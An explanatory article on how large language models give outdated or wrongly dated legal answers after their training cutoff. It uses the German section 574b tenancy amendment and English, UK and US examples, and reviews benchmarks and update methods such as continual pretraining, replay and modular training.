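# Keeping an AI system's legal knowledge current after its training cutoff

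## When a legal answer counts as current

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer legal questions from what they absorbed in training, which ends on a particular date. Legislatures and courts keep changing the law after that date. A tenant, a lawyer or an automated system that asks such a model a legal question may therefore get the rule as it stood a year or two earlier, with no sign of its age. Developers and legal publishers try to close this gap by training the model further or by giving it the current statute along with the question. To judge whether these methods work, we first have to define a current answer. The definition needs care because the newest version of a rule is often the wrong one to apply.

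### What a model keeps from its training

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. During training, its developer runs a huge collection of text through the program and, after each batch, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Anything the model can later state about tenancy law results from those adjustments. It may reproduce some passages word for word, but the weights don't store statutes by section and date, so an engineer can't look up a provision there and correct it. A rule that commentaries, judgments and advice columns repeated for twenty years also tends to affect the weights much more than an amendment that a handful of pages reported last month.

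A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Not every developer gives one. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) excluded DeepSeek from one experiment in *Asking For An Old Friend*, a study of time-sensitive questions about German statutes, because they found no reliable public source for its model's cutoff. A stated cutoff is only an outer limit, since a model's knowledge of a given subject can become sparse well before that date.

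A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and it stays fixed until someone retrains the model. A user can also supply text with a question, such as a section that parliament passed yesterday. The model draws on this text for that one answer, but its weights don't change. If the text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the model may still answer from the parametric knowledge.

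Newer law can reach a model in three ways. In retraining, the developer changes the model's weights by running the original next-word training on newer text, either from scratch or from where it stopped. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions about one amended section with the right answers. In retrieval, software searches a collection of legal texts when a user asks a question and gives the model what it finds.

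### How a rule changes

German tenancy law provides a simple example. A tenant who receives a notice of termination can object that losing the home would be a hardship which the landlord's interests do not justify, and can demand that the tenancy continue. Section 574b of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB) used to require this objection in written form, essentially a letter signed by hand. It now requires only text form, which is a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough.

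The Bundestag, the federal parliament, adopted the change on 26 September 2024, according to *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)*, a talk on such objections that the judge Siegmund (2024) gave that month. The Act is dated 23 October, the Federal Law Gazette published it on 29 October, and the new form took effect on 1 January 2025. A rule can therefore be enacted and published before anyone may rely on it.

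An amending Act is hard to understand on its own. The *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal gazette, is an Act of 74 articles meant to cut red tape. It amends section 574b of the Code in a single line, replacing the word for "in writing" with the words for "in text form". Someone has to apply that line to the Code to produce a consolidated text, meaning the statute with its amendments worked in. The general commencement clause sets the start date as the first day of the quarter after promulgation, so the reader has to work out that this was 1 January 2025. Other parts of the Act start on other days, the latest on 1 January 2030. One change to a statute on pension statements took effect from 1 January 2024, ten months before the gazette printed it, so even the law of a past date can change afterwards.

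Repeal ends a rule without replacing it. The same Act repealed, among other things, a March 1990 East German regulation on craft cooperatives that had remained in force after reunification. A repealed rule can still govern what happened while it was in force.

Transitional rules determine how a change in the law applies to situations that straddle it. The Act also replaced written form with text form for commercial leases, but leases that existed before 1 January 2025 stayed under the old wording until 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed a change to the lease in the meantime. For existing farm leases, the date was 1 July 2026. The legislature wrote no such rule for the hardship objection. In the Fiscal Code, new wording on the records that taxpayers keep about their transfer prices came into force on 30 October 2024, but the Act required taxpayers to keep applying the version of 31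 December 2022 until the end of 2024, so for two months they had to apply a different version from the one in force.

Courts can change the law without any statute changing. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, the text of the 1973 opinion stayed the same, so a model can learn only from other documents that *Roe* is no longer good law. Overruling also tends to reach further back than legislation, because courts commonly apply a new ruling to pending disputes over earlier events. This makes precedent harder to date than statute. Prior and colleagues studied only statutes and leave open whether their findings apply to countries where much legal change comes from precedent.

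### Which version governs

Each version of a provision has a validity window, the period in which it is in effect. The written-form version of section 574b was in effect until the end of 31 December 2024, and the text-form version took effect the next day. That version was still in effect when Weidt (2025) listed the new form among that year's changes to tenancy law.

A correct answer must rest on the version of the law in effect on the legally decisive date, regardless of when the question is asked, unless a transitional rule assigns the facts to another version. Without such a rule, if version *i* has effect from *s*ᵢ to *e*ᵢ and the decisive event happened on day *d*, the applicable version is the one for which *s*ᵢ ≤ *d* ≤ *e*ᵢ.

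Most of the difficulty is in choosing the date *d*. The usual principle is non-retroactivity, which means that the law at the time of the relevant events governs, even if a court hears the dispute much later. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese judgments from after the country's Civil Code took effect in 2021, gives the example of a 2023 decision about a guarantee from 2016, which the older law can still govern. The paper also notes exceptions, where newer provisions apply retroactively to fill a gap in the earlier law or to protect the parties' rights better. Even with a list of effective dates, someone still has to decide which event in a case determines the applicable law.

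In the German study's cases, different events determine which version of the law applies. For the hardship objection, it is the tenant's declaration. In another case, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge was available and there was no urgency. The law in force on the date of the order applies, so the officer lacked the authority, which he would have had from 24 August that year. In a third case, an auditor negligently passed faulty accounts in March 2020. The law in force at the time of that breach of duty applies, so a client who lost 1.2 million euros could recover only 1 million, although the later version of the cap would have covered the whole loss. The auditor's case also draws on several other sections of the Commercial Code, and a case of that kind can need the old version of one provision and the current version of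 the next. The version therefore has to be chosen separately for each provision, rather than by a single date for the whole case.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a set of test questions drawn from Thai court decisions, about half of which cite law that has since changed. It grades answers against the law in force on the date of the decision rather than the date of the events. This is practical because every judgment carries a date, while the decisive event may be hard to extract. The two dates give the same result when no amendment fell between them. When one did, the results can differ, and the date of the events looks like the safer default for most questions of substantive law.

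People who ask for "the current law" may have any of three texts in mind. The newest text is whatever a legislature or government published last, whether or not it has effect. The German government's tenancy bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (2026), was newer than anything in the Civil Code when it went to the Bundestag on 1 July 2026, and on that day it bound no one. The law in force is the text that has legal effect on a given date, usually today. The applicable version is the one that governs a particular set of facts, and it may be older than the law in force. For an objection that a tenant sends by email under section 574b, the three come apart like this:

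| Day of the question | Day of the email | Newest published text | Law in force on the day of the question | Applicable version | Objection in valid form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2024 | 14 November 2024 | text form | written form | written form | no |
| 1 March 2025 | 20 February 2025 | text form | text form | text form | yes |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 February 2024 | text form | text form | written form | no |

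A system that always fetches the newest text answers only the March 2025 question correctly. A system that always uses the law currently in force also answers the November 2024 question correctly, but it still fails on the old email.

### The email of February 2025

Prior and colleagues based a test question on this amendment. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord rejects the objection because it was not a hand-signed letter. Under the amendment, the objection is valid in form, but it would not have been a year earlier.

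A model whose training data ends on 1 November 2024, the study's cutoff for this group of questions, may well have seen the new rule. The gazette had printed the Act three days earlier, and Siegmund's talk had described the change in September. But the training data cannot contain a text that describes the new rule as the law in force. Siegmund correctly said that under the version "currently" in force the tenant must object in writing, and that in future text form will suffice. That statement goes out of date on 1 January 2025, and models often learn such statements without the date on the cover page. The few announcements of the future rule also carry little weight against the many older pages that mention only written form. Asked about February 2025, the model will probably answer that the email was invalid. That answer is stale because it rests on a rule that the legislature had already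 amended by the date that matters.

Suppose the developer then updates the model and someone asks about an email from February 2024. The right answer is still that the objection failed. An update that only replaced "written form" with "text form" would correct the first answer but make this one wrong. This error is newer-law bias, which means applying the latest version of a law to facts that an earlier version governs. To avoid it, the update has to add the new rule with a start date and keep the old rule with an end date. The legal publisher Haufe's entry on the subject gives the old form, the new form and the date of the change, 1 January 2025. A text like this is more useful for updating a model than a page that gives only the current rule.

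The date of a web page does not show how current the law on it is. In May 2024 the English translation of the Civil Code on Gesetze im Internet, the German federal government's statute site, covered amendments only up to an Act of August 2021 and carried a warning that the German text might be more recent. A model trained on that page would have learned from an official text that was almost three years old. This did no harm for section 574b, which required written form in both 2021 and 2024.

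If the user gives no date, the model should probably give both rules and the day one replaced the other, or ask when the tenant sent the email.

### Who relies on the answer

Lawyers already use AI systems for legal research. Prior and colleagues cite a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,702 respondents in which the use of such tools in legal practice rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. Of the current users, 40 percent worked with them daily and 73 percent used them for legal research, which was among the most common purposes. Because the survey had no respondents from Germany, they also cite a 2024 survey of 558 attorneys by the Bavarian lawyers' association, in which 73.1 percent of those who used AI or planned to named legal research as a purpose. The facts in a litigator's case are usually some years old, so a research answer needs to use the version of the law that applies to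 those facts.

Members of the public also ask legal questions, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues report for Thailand, and they are less able to check the answers. The harm from an error depends on whether it makes the rule sound stricter or looser than it is. A tenant told in February 2025 that only a signed letter counts will post a letter, which also satisfies the new rule, and lose the price of a stamp. But if that tenant has already sent an email and the deadline has passed, the same wrong answer may persuade them to give up a valid objection. A tenant told in November 2024 that an email was enough could have lost the right to stay.

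The remaining group is software that acts for people. Imagine an AI agent that handles a landlord's correspondence under instructions to stay within the law. If its weights still hold the 2024 rule in 2025, it could wrongly reject emailed objections from every tenant in the portfolio, perhaps before any lawyer reviews them. Such an agent mostly needs the law in force today to decide what to do next, along with warning of changes that take effect next month. If it has to assess an email that a tenant sent two years ago, though, it needs the law as it stood then, just as a litigator would.

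## Errors from outdated legal knowledge

An AI agent that still rejects emailed objections in 2025 is applying a superseded rule, one that the legislature has replaced. The mistake is hard to spot because section 574b still governs the tenant's objection and only the required form has changed. Other changes in the law cause different kinds of outdated answers, so a check that catches an old version of a section may miss them.

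### Repealed, new, pending and overruled law

Section 21 notices in England, which let a landlord end a private tenancy without giving a reason, are an example of repeal. According to Mansfield District Council's *Advice for landlords*, the Renters' Rights Act became law on 27 October 2025 and ended these "no fault" evictions from 1 May 2026. A model with a training cutoff in early 2025 will probably still explain how to serve the notice. Saying that section 21 is gone can also be wrong, because a notice issued before 1 May can still lead to an eviction afterwards. Harlow Council tells tenants in *Changes to private renting law (Renters’ Rights Act)* that landlords can no longer use section 21. A model that learned only that sentence might tell a tenant to ignore a notice issued in April.

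When a law is absent from the training data, the model may have no old provision to cite. Age UK's *The Renters' Rights Act* (2026) explains that the Act banned rent bidding, in which applicants offer more than the advertised rent, and limited rent in advance to one month. If someone asks an older model in June 2026 whether a landlord may demand six months' rent up front, it will probably answer that the law sets no limit. Checking whether the cited provisions are still in force won't catch this error if the answer cites none.

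A rule that has been enacted but is not yet in force can cause errors both before and after it takes effect. In Britain, an employee currently needs two years of service for protection against ordinary unfair dismissal. On 1 January 2027 this falls to six months and the cap on compensation disappears, according to the government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*. The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains the change, but separate regulations bring it into force, according to Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). A model may therefore have learned the new rule without its start date. If an employee is dismissed after eight months' service, a model would be wrong to tell her that she has a claim if the dismissal was in October 2026, or that she has none if it was in February 2027. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the new rule applies based on when the employment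 ends, which for a dismissal with notice is the day the notice expires. An employee given notice in December 2026 that expires in January 2027 is therefore covered by the new rule.

An overruled precedent is a decision that a later court has declared no longer good law. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the new decision. If a model was trained before that day, its training data can include lawyers' predictions of the change but not the decision itself.

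A model given the full text of a new opinion may still fail to identify which precedents it overrules. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion, with a median length of 17,607 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, answered correctly 73 and 71 percent of the time. One typical error was naming a case that the opinion only discussed.

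The researchers then made the task easier by naming both cases and asking whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly answered yes in 75 percent of cases and answered no in 55 of the 236. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and was right in 42 percent of cases. Accuracy was lower for older opinions. On the open question, GPT-5 was right in 82 percent of cases where the overruling dated from 1954 or later but in 35 percent where it dated from 1810 to 1881, although the earlier group contains only 17 pairs.

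Outdated law has also appeared in court filings. The French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin maintains a database of more than 1,300 decisions on AI-generated errors in legal documents. Of some 50 decisions from 4 to 17 November 2025, most involve invented cases and two are tagged for repealed law. In one of those two, *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a federal court in Colorado ordered a lawyer to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs, though the filing also contained four invented cases. Later entries include overturned precedents, two in a self-represented party's filing in Oregon in December 2025 and one in a lawyer's filing in Georgia the following month.

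These four cases are weak evidence that training cutoffs cause errors, because the database doesn't identify the AI tool used in any of them and lawyers cited overruled cases long before they had chatbots. The low count also doesn't show that citations of outdated law are rare. An opponent can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but a repealed section looks genuine to anyone who finds an old copy.

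### A German test with 312 questions

The premature advice about unfair dismissal is an example of newer-law bias, the opposite of a stale answer. An update can fix one of these errors and cause the other, so a useful test has to include questions that check for both.

Prior and colleagues built such a test from six German statutes covering civil law, criminal procedure, tax procedure, income tax, building law and commercial law. They took the old and new texts from buzer.de, a private website that records when each version was in force. A program picked a provision at random and prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, to check whether an amendment had changed the provision's substance, such as a right, a deadline or an amount. If it had, the model wrote a short case containing a date, and a reference answer.

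The date of the facts determines what a question tests. In the questions on later amendments, the facts fall after 1 November 2024, and only a version of the law that took effect after that day gives the right answer. In the pre-amendment questions, such as the one about the blood sample of March 2017, the facts predate an amendment, so the current version gives the wrong answer. The auditor's case belongs to a harder group, in which the answer depends on several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version.

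Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer checked all 697 questions the program produced and kept 312. They rejected a question if the amendment was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, the question combined several issues, or the reference answer contained a legal error. This left 115 questions on later amendments, 113 pre-amendment questions on one provision, and 84 pre-amendment questions on several provisions.

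Each model answered in four settings. In one, it had only its parametric knowledge, and in another, it could use web search. In the other two, software supplied statute text after a date filter removed versions that were not valid on the date in the question. In one of these, the software found the relevant sections by comparing their text with the question, and in the other, the model chose them from the statute's table of contents.

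Gemini 3 Flash Preview then graded every answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. To check these grades, a legal expert independently marked 192 answers. Agreement was 0.86 for outcomes but only 0.55 for the cited provisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The table gives the percentage of answers that earned full marks, first for outcome and then for reasoning.

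| Questions | Model | No sources | Web search | Dated text, found by similarity | Dated text, found by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later amendments | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 3 | 83 / 50 | 83 / 46 |
| Later amendments | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 0 | 63 / 17 | 87 / 51 | 83 / 50 |
| Pre-amendment, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 12 | 47 / 26 | 73 / 45 | 73 / 48 |
| Pre-amendment, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 4 | 64 / 42 | 79 / 53 | 81 / 49 |
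| Pre-amendment, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 4 | 40 / 5 | 50 / 34 | 44 / 26 |
| Pre-amendment, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 5 | 39 / 8 | 57 / 18 | 62 / 29 |
| Pre-amendment, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 0 | 64 / 32 | 74 / 29 | 79 / 37 |
| Pre-amendment, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 / 0 | 30 / 1 | 39 / 7 | 45 / 12 |

### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

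Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 percent of the questions about later amendments, and its reasoning was never fully correct. The 40 percent means little because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, and a coin toss would get about half of those right. A model that applied the old rule correctly should do far worse than that, because the reviewers had removed questions where the old and new rules lead to the same result. ChatGPT-5.1 was right about the outcome on 46 questions but earned full marks for the version of the law on only 16. At least 30 of its right outcomes therefore came without full marks for the version, perhaps because it guessed or made a lucky mistake in applying the old rule.

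ChatGPT-5.1 also never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and was right on 24 percent of the questions, or about 30 percent of those it answered. Its refusals are arguably the better behaviour, since a user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. But they are hard to interpret because the prompt required the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence when the information was insufficient. No legal texts were provided in this setting, so a model that followed the prompt literally would refuse every question.

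Web search raised the share of right outcomes to 47 percent for ChatGPT-5.1 and 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models differed much more on versions, where Claude's share of full marks rose from 5 to 56 percent and ChatGPT's only from 14 to 17. Searching was optional, so ChatGPT may often have answered without looking anything up. The web also contains plenty of outdated law, which a search can easily return. Property118's *Letting agents urged to fix outdated website content under Renters’ Rights Act* reports that, after section 21 ended, the trade body Propertymark warned letting agents that their websites might still present section 21 notices as current.

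With dated statute text, both models reached the right outcome on 83 to 87 percent of the questions, but fully correct reasoning stayed at 46 to 51 percent. Average grades in these settings were between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion, so many of the other answers must have lost only part of a mark. A lawyer would still have to check the argument even when the model had been given the right text.

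### Older facts in the German study

For the pre-amendment questions, Prior and colleagues used newer models that had probably seen both the old and the new version in training. Without sources, the models got full marks for getting the version right on only 12 to 35 percent of the questions about a single provision. When given legal text with dates, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its share of correct outcomes from 35 percent to about 80 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 reached at most 50 percent with the same kind of help, so the benefit depends heavily on how well a model uses the text it receives.

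Prior and colleagues also tested whether models do worse on older facts, by comparing questions dated before and after 30 October 2014. With web search, the average outcome grade was 0.20 to 0.24 higher for the more recent questions. They found no statistically significant difference in the other settings, and they call their evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed. The comparison concerns the age of the facts, so it doesn't show whether a model that chose the wrong version had chosen a newer one.

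The study has other limits. A language model invented the cases, and each includes a clear date that a real client might not remember. Another model from the same family graded the answers. Of the 312 questions, 39 are near-duplicates that belong to pairs about the same amendment. The groups are also small, so a result of 40 percent in a group of 115 questions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. All five models date from 2025 and have since had successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. They are better evidence of how the error arises and how much dated text can help.

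### The direction of the error in Chinese judgments

Huang and colleagues used real disputes to examine which wrong version of the law models choose. On 1 January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contract, property, marriage and other subjects. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024 for a test called TALD-Bench. The court had cited one of the old statutes in half of the judgments and the Code in the other half. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply.

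The score for a case is the number of provisions that the model and the court both cite in the same version, divided by the number that either of them cites. Suppose the court cites three articles of the old Contract Law. If the model cites two of these and one irrelevant article, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it cites the articles that replaced all three in the Code, it scores 0. A low score can therefore result from citing articles on the wrong subject as well as from citing the wrong version, but the difficulty of choosing the right subject affects both halves of the test.

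The main test covered nine models from 2025 and 2026 with their reasoning modes on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases from each half and repeated this four times. Every model averaged above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. GPT-5.4 scored highest on old-law cases, at 0.237. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.820 on new-law cases and 0.014 on old-law cases, so it almost never applied the older statute.

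Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors consisted of citing the Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse error accounted for at most 14 percent. This is much more direct evidence of a bias toward newer law than the German study provides.

Failure to learn the old law does not fully explain the models' errors. Huang and colleagues showed them 50 provisions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from the Code or from the earlier statute. The models were right 88 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also scored above 80 percent on questions about the rules that determine when the Code applies, though there were only 16 of these. Such questions make it explicit that the choice between old and new law matters, whereas a case file contains dates but no such prompt.

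The researchers therefore tried two hints. The weaker one reminded the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, without stating any rule. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.135 to 0.474 at high reasoning effort. The stronger hint, which explained the principle of non-retroactivity and its exceptions, raised the score of Qwen3-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.028 to 0.512 in its reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to 0.156 at its highest effort. Most scores stayed near or below 0.5 even with a hint. The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, so the results can't show whether the same reminder would lead models to apply old statutes to new disputes.

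They also looked at how the hints affected the written reasoning of four open models. At each point where the reasoning mentioned a statute or its period of effect, they computed the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one word is almost certain and higher when several are plausible. Both hints raised the average entropy in all four models. In Qwen3-30B, for example, the stronger hint raised it from 0.315 to 0.462, while the score on old-law cases rose from 0.020 to 0.450. This fits the idea that models normally settle on the newer statute too early, but higher entropy does not prove that a model weighed both versions.

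The reference answers come from the courts' own citations, so a model that chose the right statute would lose marks if the judge had cited the wrong one. Two of the researchers checked only about 1 percent of the judgments, mainly to confirm that the software had extracted the text correctly. The study also covers only one country and one unusually large change in the law, and a model may well handle a famous new code differently from a one-line amendment to a tenancy provision.

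### Does stronger reasoning help?

The Chinese results give little support to the idea that better reasoning would fix the error if models know both versions and the rules for choosing between them. Huang and colleagues compared scores on old-law cases with the same models' published results on tests of science, academic problems and programming. The rank correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that both tests rank the models identically. Giving a model more reasoning effort did not reliably raise its score either. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 from its lowest setting to its highest, and Qwen3-30B fell from 0.292 without its reasoning mode to 0.020 with it. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort.

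*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean study, found a clearer benefit from more reasoning. Models received a summary of a judgment and a description of a later or earlier change in the law, then chose which of four combinations of act and trial dates would lead to the same result. When the old rule governed, GPT-5 was right 5 percent of the time at minimal reasoning effort, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It reached 43 percent at low effort and 50 percent at medium effort. High effort brought no further gain, at 49 percent, and GPT-5 still did much better when the new rule governed, at 77 percent. The set has only 100 questions of this kind, of which 8 concern amended statutes and the rest concern overturned precedents and provisions that the Constitutional Court struck down.

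The two studies may be more compatible than they seem. Every question in the Korean study mentions that the law changed and asks about dates, much as the hints did in the Chinese test. With the hints, the correlations between general reasoning and scores on old-law cases rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. These correlations are based on 13 model settings, or 10 for programming, so the weaker ones could be due to chance. But both studies fit the view that reasoning helps once something directs the model to consider time, and often helps little before then.

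Huang and colleagues also tested newer models without hints. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 without reasoning, 0.410 at medium effort and 0.329 at maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to 0.3 at every setting. These scores are higher than in the main test, but the models still did worse on old-law cases than on new-law ones at every setting. As GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its score on new-law cases also fell from 0.788 to 0.682. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna gained 0.33 on old-law cases at its second-highest effort but lost 0.19 on new-law ones. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from choosing the old statutes more often, including in cases where the Code applies.

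## Retraining a model on newer law

A model can answer the question about the February 2025 email without supplied text only if its weights reflect the new rule. The most thorough way to do this is to repeat the kind of training that taught the model the old rule. The developer can train from scratch, which is called full retraining, or start from an existing model's weights, which is called continual pretraining. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to update language models, describes full retraining as too expensive for frequent updates, so most research is about continual pretraining.

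### From new text to a finished model

The developer first collects the new text. For law this means statutes, judgments and commentary, usually alongside a fresh crawl of the web, from which software removes duplicates and junk. The training program then works through the collection and computes a loss for each passage:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of words in the passage and *P* is the probability the model gave to each actual word, given the words before it. In the sentence "The tenant must declare the objection in text form," the word "text" adds 3.9 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 2 percent, but only 0.1 if the model gave it 90 percent. After each batch, training adjusts the weights to lower this loss.

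Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a model's weights towards the end of the original training, so they have to enlarge them again before new text can have much effect. Larger adjustments also do more damage to the model's existing knowledge, because the same weights serve many subjects. This is called forgetting, and the usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the original training data into the new text. Chen and colleagues conclude that a mix with 5 to 15 percent old data consistently preserves general abilities, although the best share varies with the model and the task. They also describe a "stability gap", in which performance drops at first and then recovers, so a developer who tests too early may wrongly conclude that the update has failed.

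A model that has only had next-word training can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example questions and answers, then adjust it using people's judgments of its replies. Continual pretraining can undo some of this work. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a finished chat model became worse at following instructions after more next-word training. It is safer to update the version of the model from before fine-tuning and then repeat the later stages, but this delays the release.

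### When old pages outnumber the new statute

Suppose that 1,000 pages in the training data say the tenant's objection needs written form, 20 say it needs text form, and nothing in the preceding words distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives "written" the probability *p* and "text" the rest, the average loss at that word is

−(1000/1020) log *p* − (20/1020) log (1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 1000/1020, or 98 percent. A model that has learned this collection as well as it possibly can will therefore still give the new rule a probability of only 2 percent. The page counts are invented, but any lopsided count gives the same kind of result. The new statute is in the training data and the model still states the old rule.

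Training only on the 20 new pages would move the weights much further, at the risk of more forgetting. Repeating the new pages 50 times makes the counts equal but also teaches the model to neglect the old rule, even for old facts. A better option is to open every page with the period for which its statement of the law is valid. The model could then use the dates to tell the two groups apart, and learn "written" for 2024 and "text" for 2025. But someone has to supply those dates, since most web pages don't state them reliably.

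### The effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that old copies can outweigh new ones on a large scale. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. To find it, they collected a version of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss above, so it is lowest for the version whose wording the model predicts best.

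The RedPajama models, an openly documented family from 2023, were trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest for versions from around the middle of 2019. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in their training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose new editions contain a lot of old text. Software for removing duplicates missed many of these copies because they differed slightly in wording or even just in spacing.

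Removing the original site from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The developers of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own pages from their web data, but copies on other sites remained, and the models best matched the version of Wikipedia from around January 2020. A developer who excluded an official website's copy of an outdated statute would still have the copies from law firms' blogs.

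Repetition did help in one case. Three older model families were trained on a collection whose compilers had deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. All three closely matched Wikipedia as of that month. A model trained on the same collection without the extra copies matched an earlier date.

Cheng and colleagues tested Wikipedia and newspaper articles rather than statutes, although their example of the danger is an outdated tax code. Their method might also miss a legal amendment. Section 574b changed by a few words, so the old and new versions would have almost the same perplexity even if the model had learned only one of them.

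Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used questions instead of perplexity so that they could test commercial models whose word probabilities they couldn't see. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical method to find dates when the average grade suddenly dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 on later events.

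The researchers suggest that Claude's first drop may reflect an early round of training followed by a lighter update. That seems doubtful, because at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, show a drop in the second half of February 2023. A shared cause is more likely, such as a change in the test questions or in the news available on the web. The last drop for each model is probably the more useful figure. Asking a model for its cutoff does not replace this test, because the answer can be wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, the model's answer was September 2021, while OpenAI gave July 2024.

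### Training in date order

If recent text matters most, a developer could train a model on legal documents in chronological order, ending with the newest law. *ChronosLex* (T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) tested this on six tasks in which a small model sorts legal documents into categories, such as the topics of British and EU legislation or the human rights at issue in a European Court of Human Rights case. The researchers first compared models trained on the older half of the data with models trained on the newer half, using the same number of documents in each. Models trained on the newer half did better on later documents in all six tasks, and models trained on both halves did better still.

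Training on all the data in date order helped in three tasks and hurt in three. On broad topics in UK legislation, the score rose from 75.0 to 78.7 out of 100, while on broad topics in EU legislation it fell from 67.7 to 66.3. The researchers attribute the losses to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to the last documents it was trained on. Adding replay raised these two scores to 80.3 and 68.3, higher than with random order or date order alone.

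These results fit the general picture of forgetting, but they provide little evidence about whether a model retains old law after an update. T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested the models only on later documents because they saw limited practical need for good performance on past ones. That may be reasonable for sorting new documents by topic, but a litigator whose client's email dates from February 2024 needs a model that still knows the law from that time.

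### Adding modules instead of overwriting

T.Y.S.S and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, protected older knowledge by freezing the weights of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and training only a small added module. They trained it on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in date order. When the perplexity of incoming judgments rose well above its recent average, the program froze that module and added another, which started as a copy of the last. Adding modules at fixed intervals instead worked almost as well, with an average perplexity of 2.50 against 2.48.

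When the model receives a text, the program compares it with each module's training texts. If *dᵢ* is the distance to the closest group of training texts for module *i*, that module gets the weight (1/*dᵢ*) / Σ(1/*dⱼ*), and the program averages the modules in these proportions. The full system reached a perplexity of 2.46, compared with 3.22 for plain continued training of the whole model and 2.45 for the best form of replay. It trained less than 1 percent as many weights as the replay method. Replay did better at writing the next paragraph of 750 newer judgments, scoring 69.5 for factual consistency with the real paragraphs, compared with 65.3 for the modular system.

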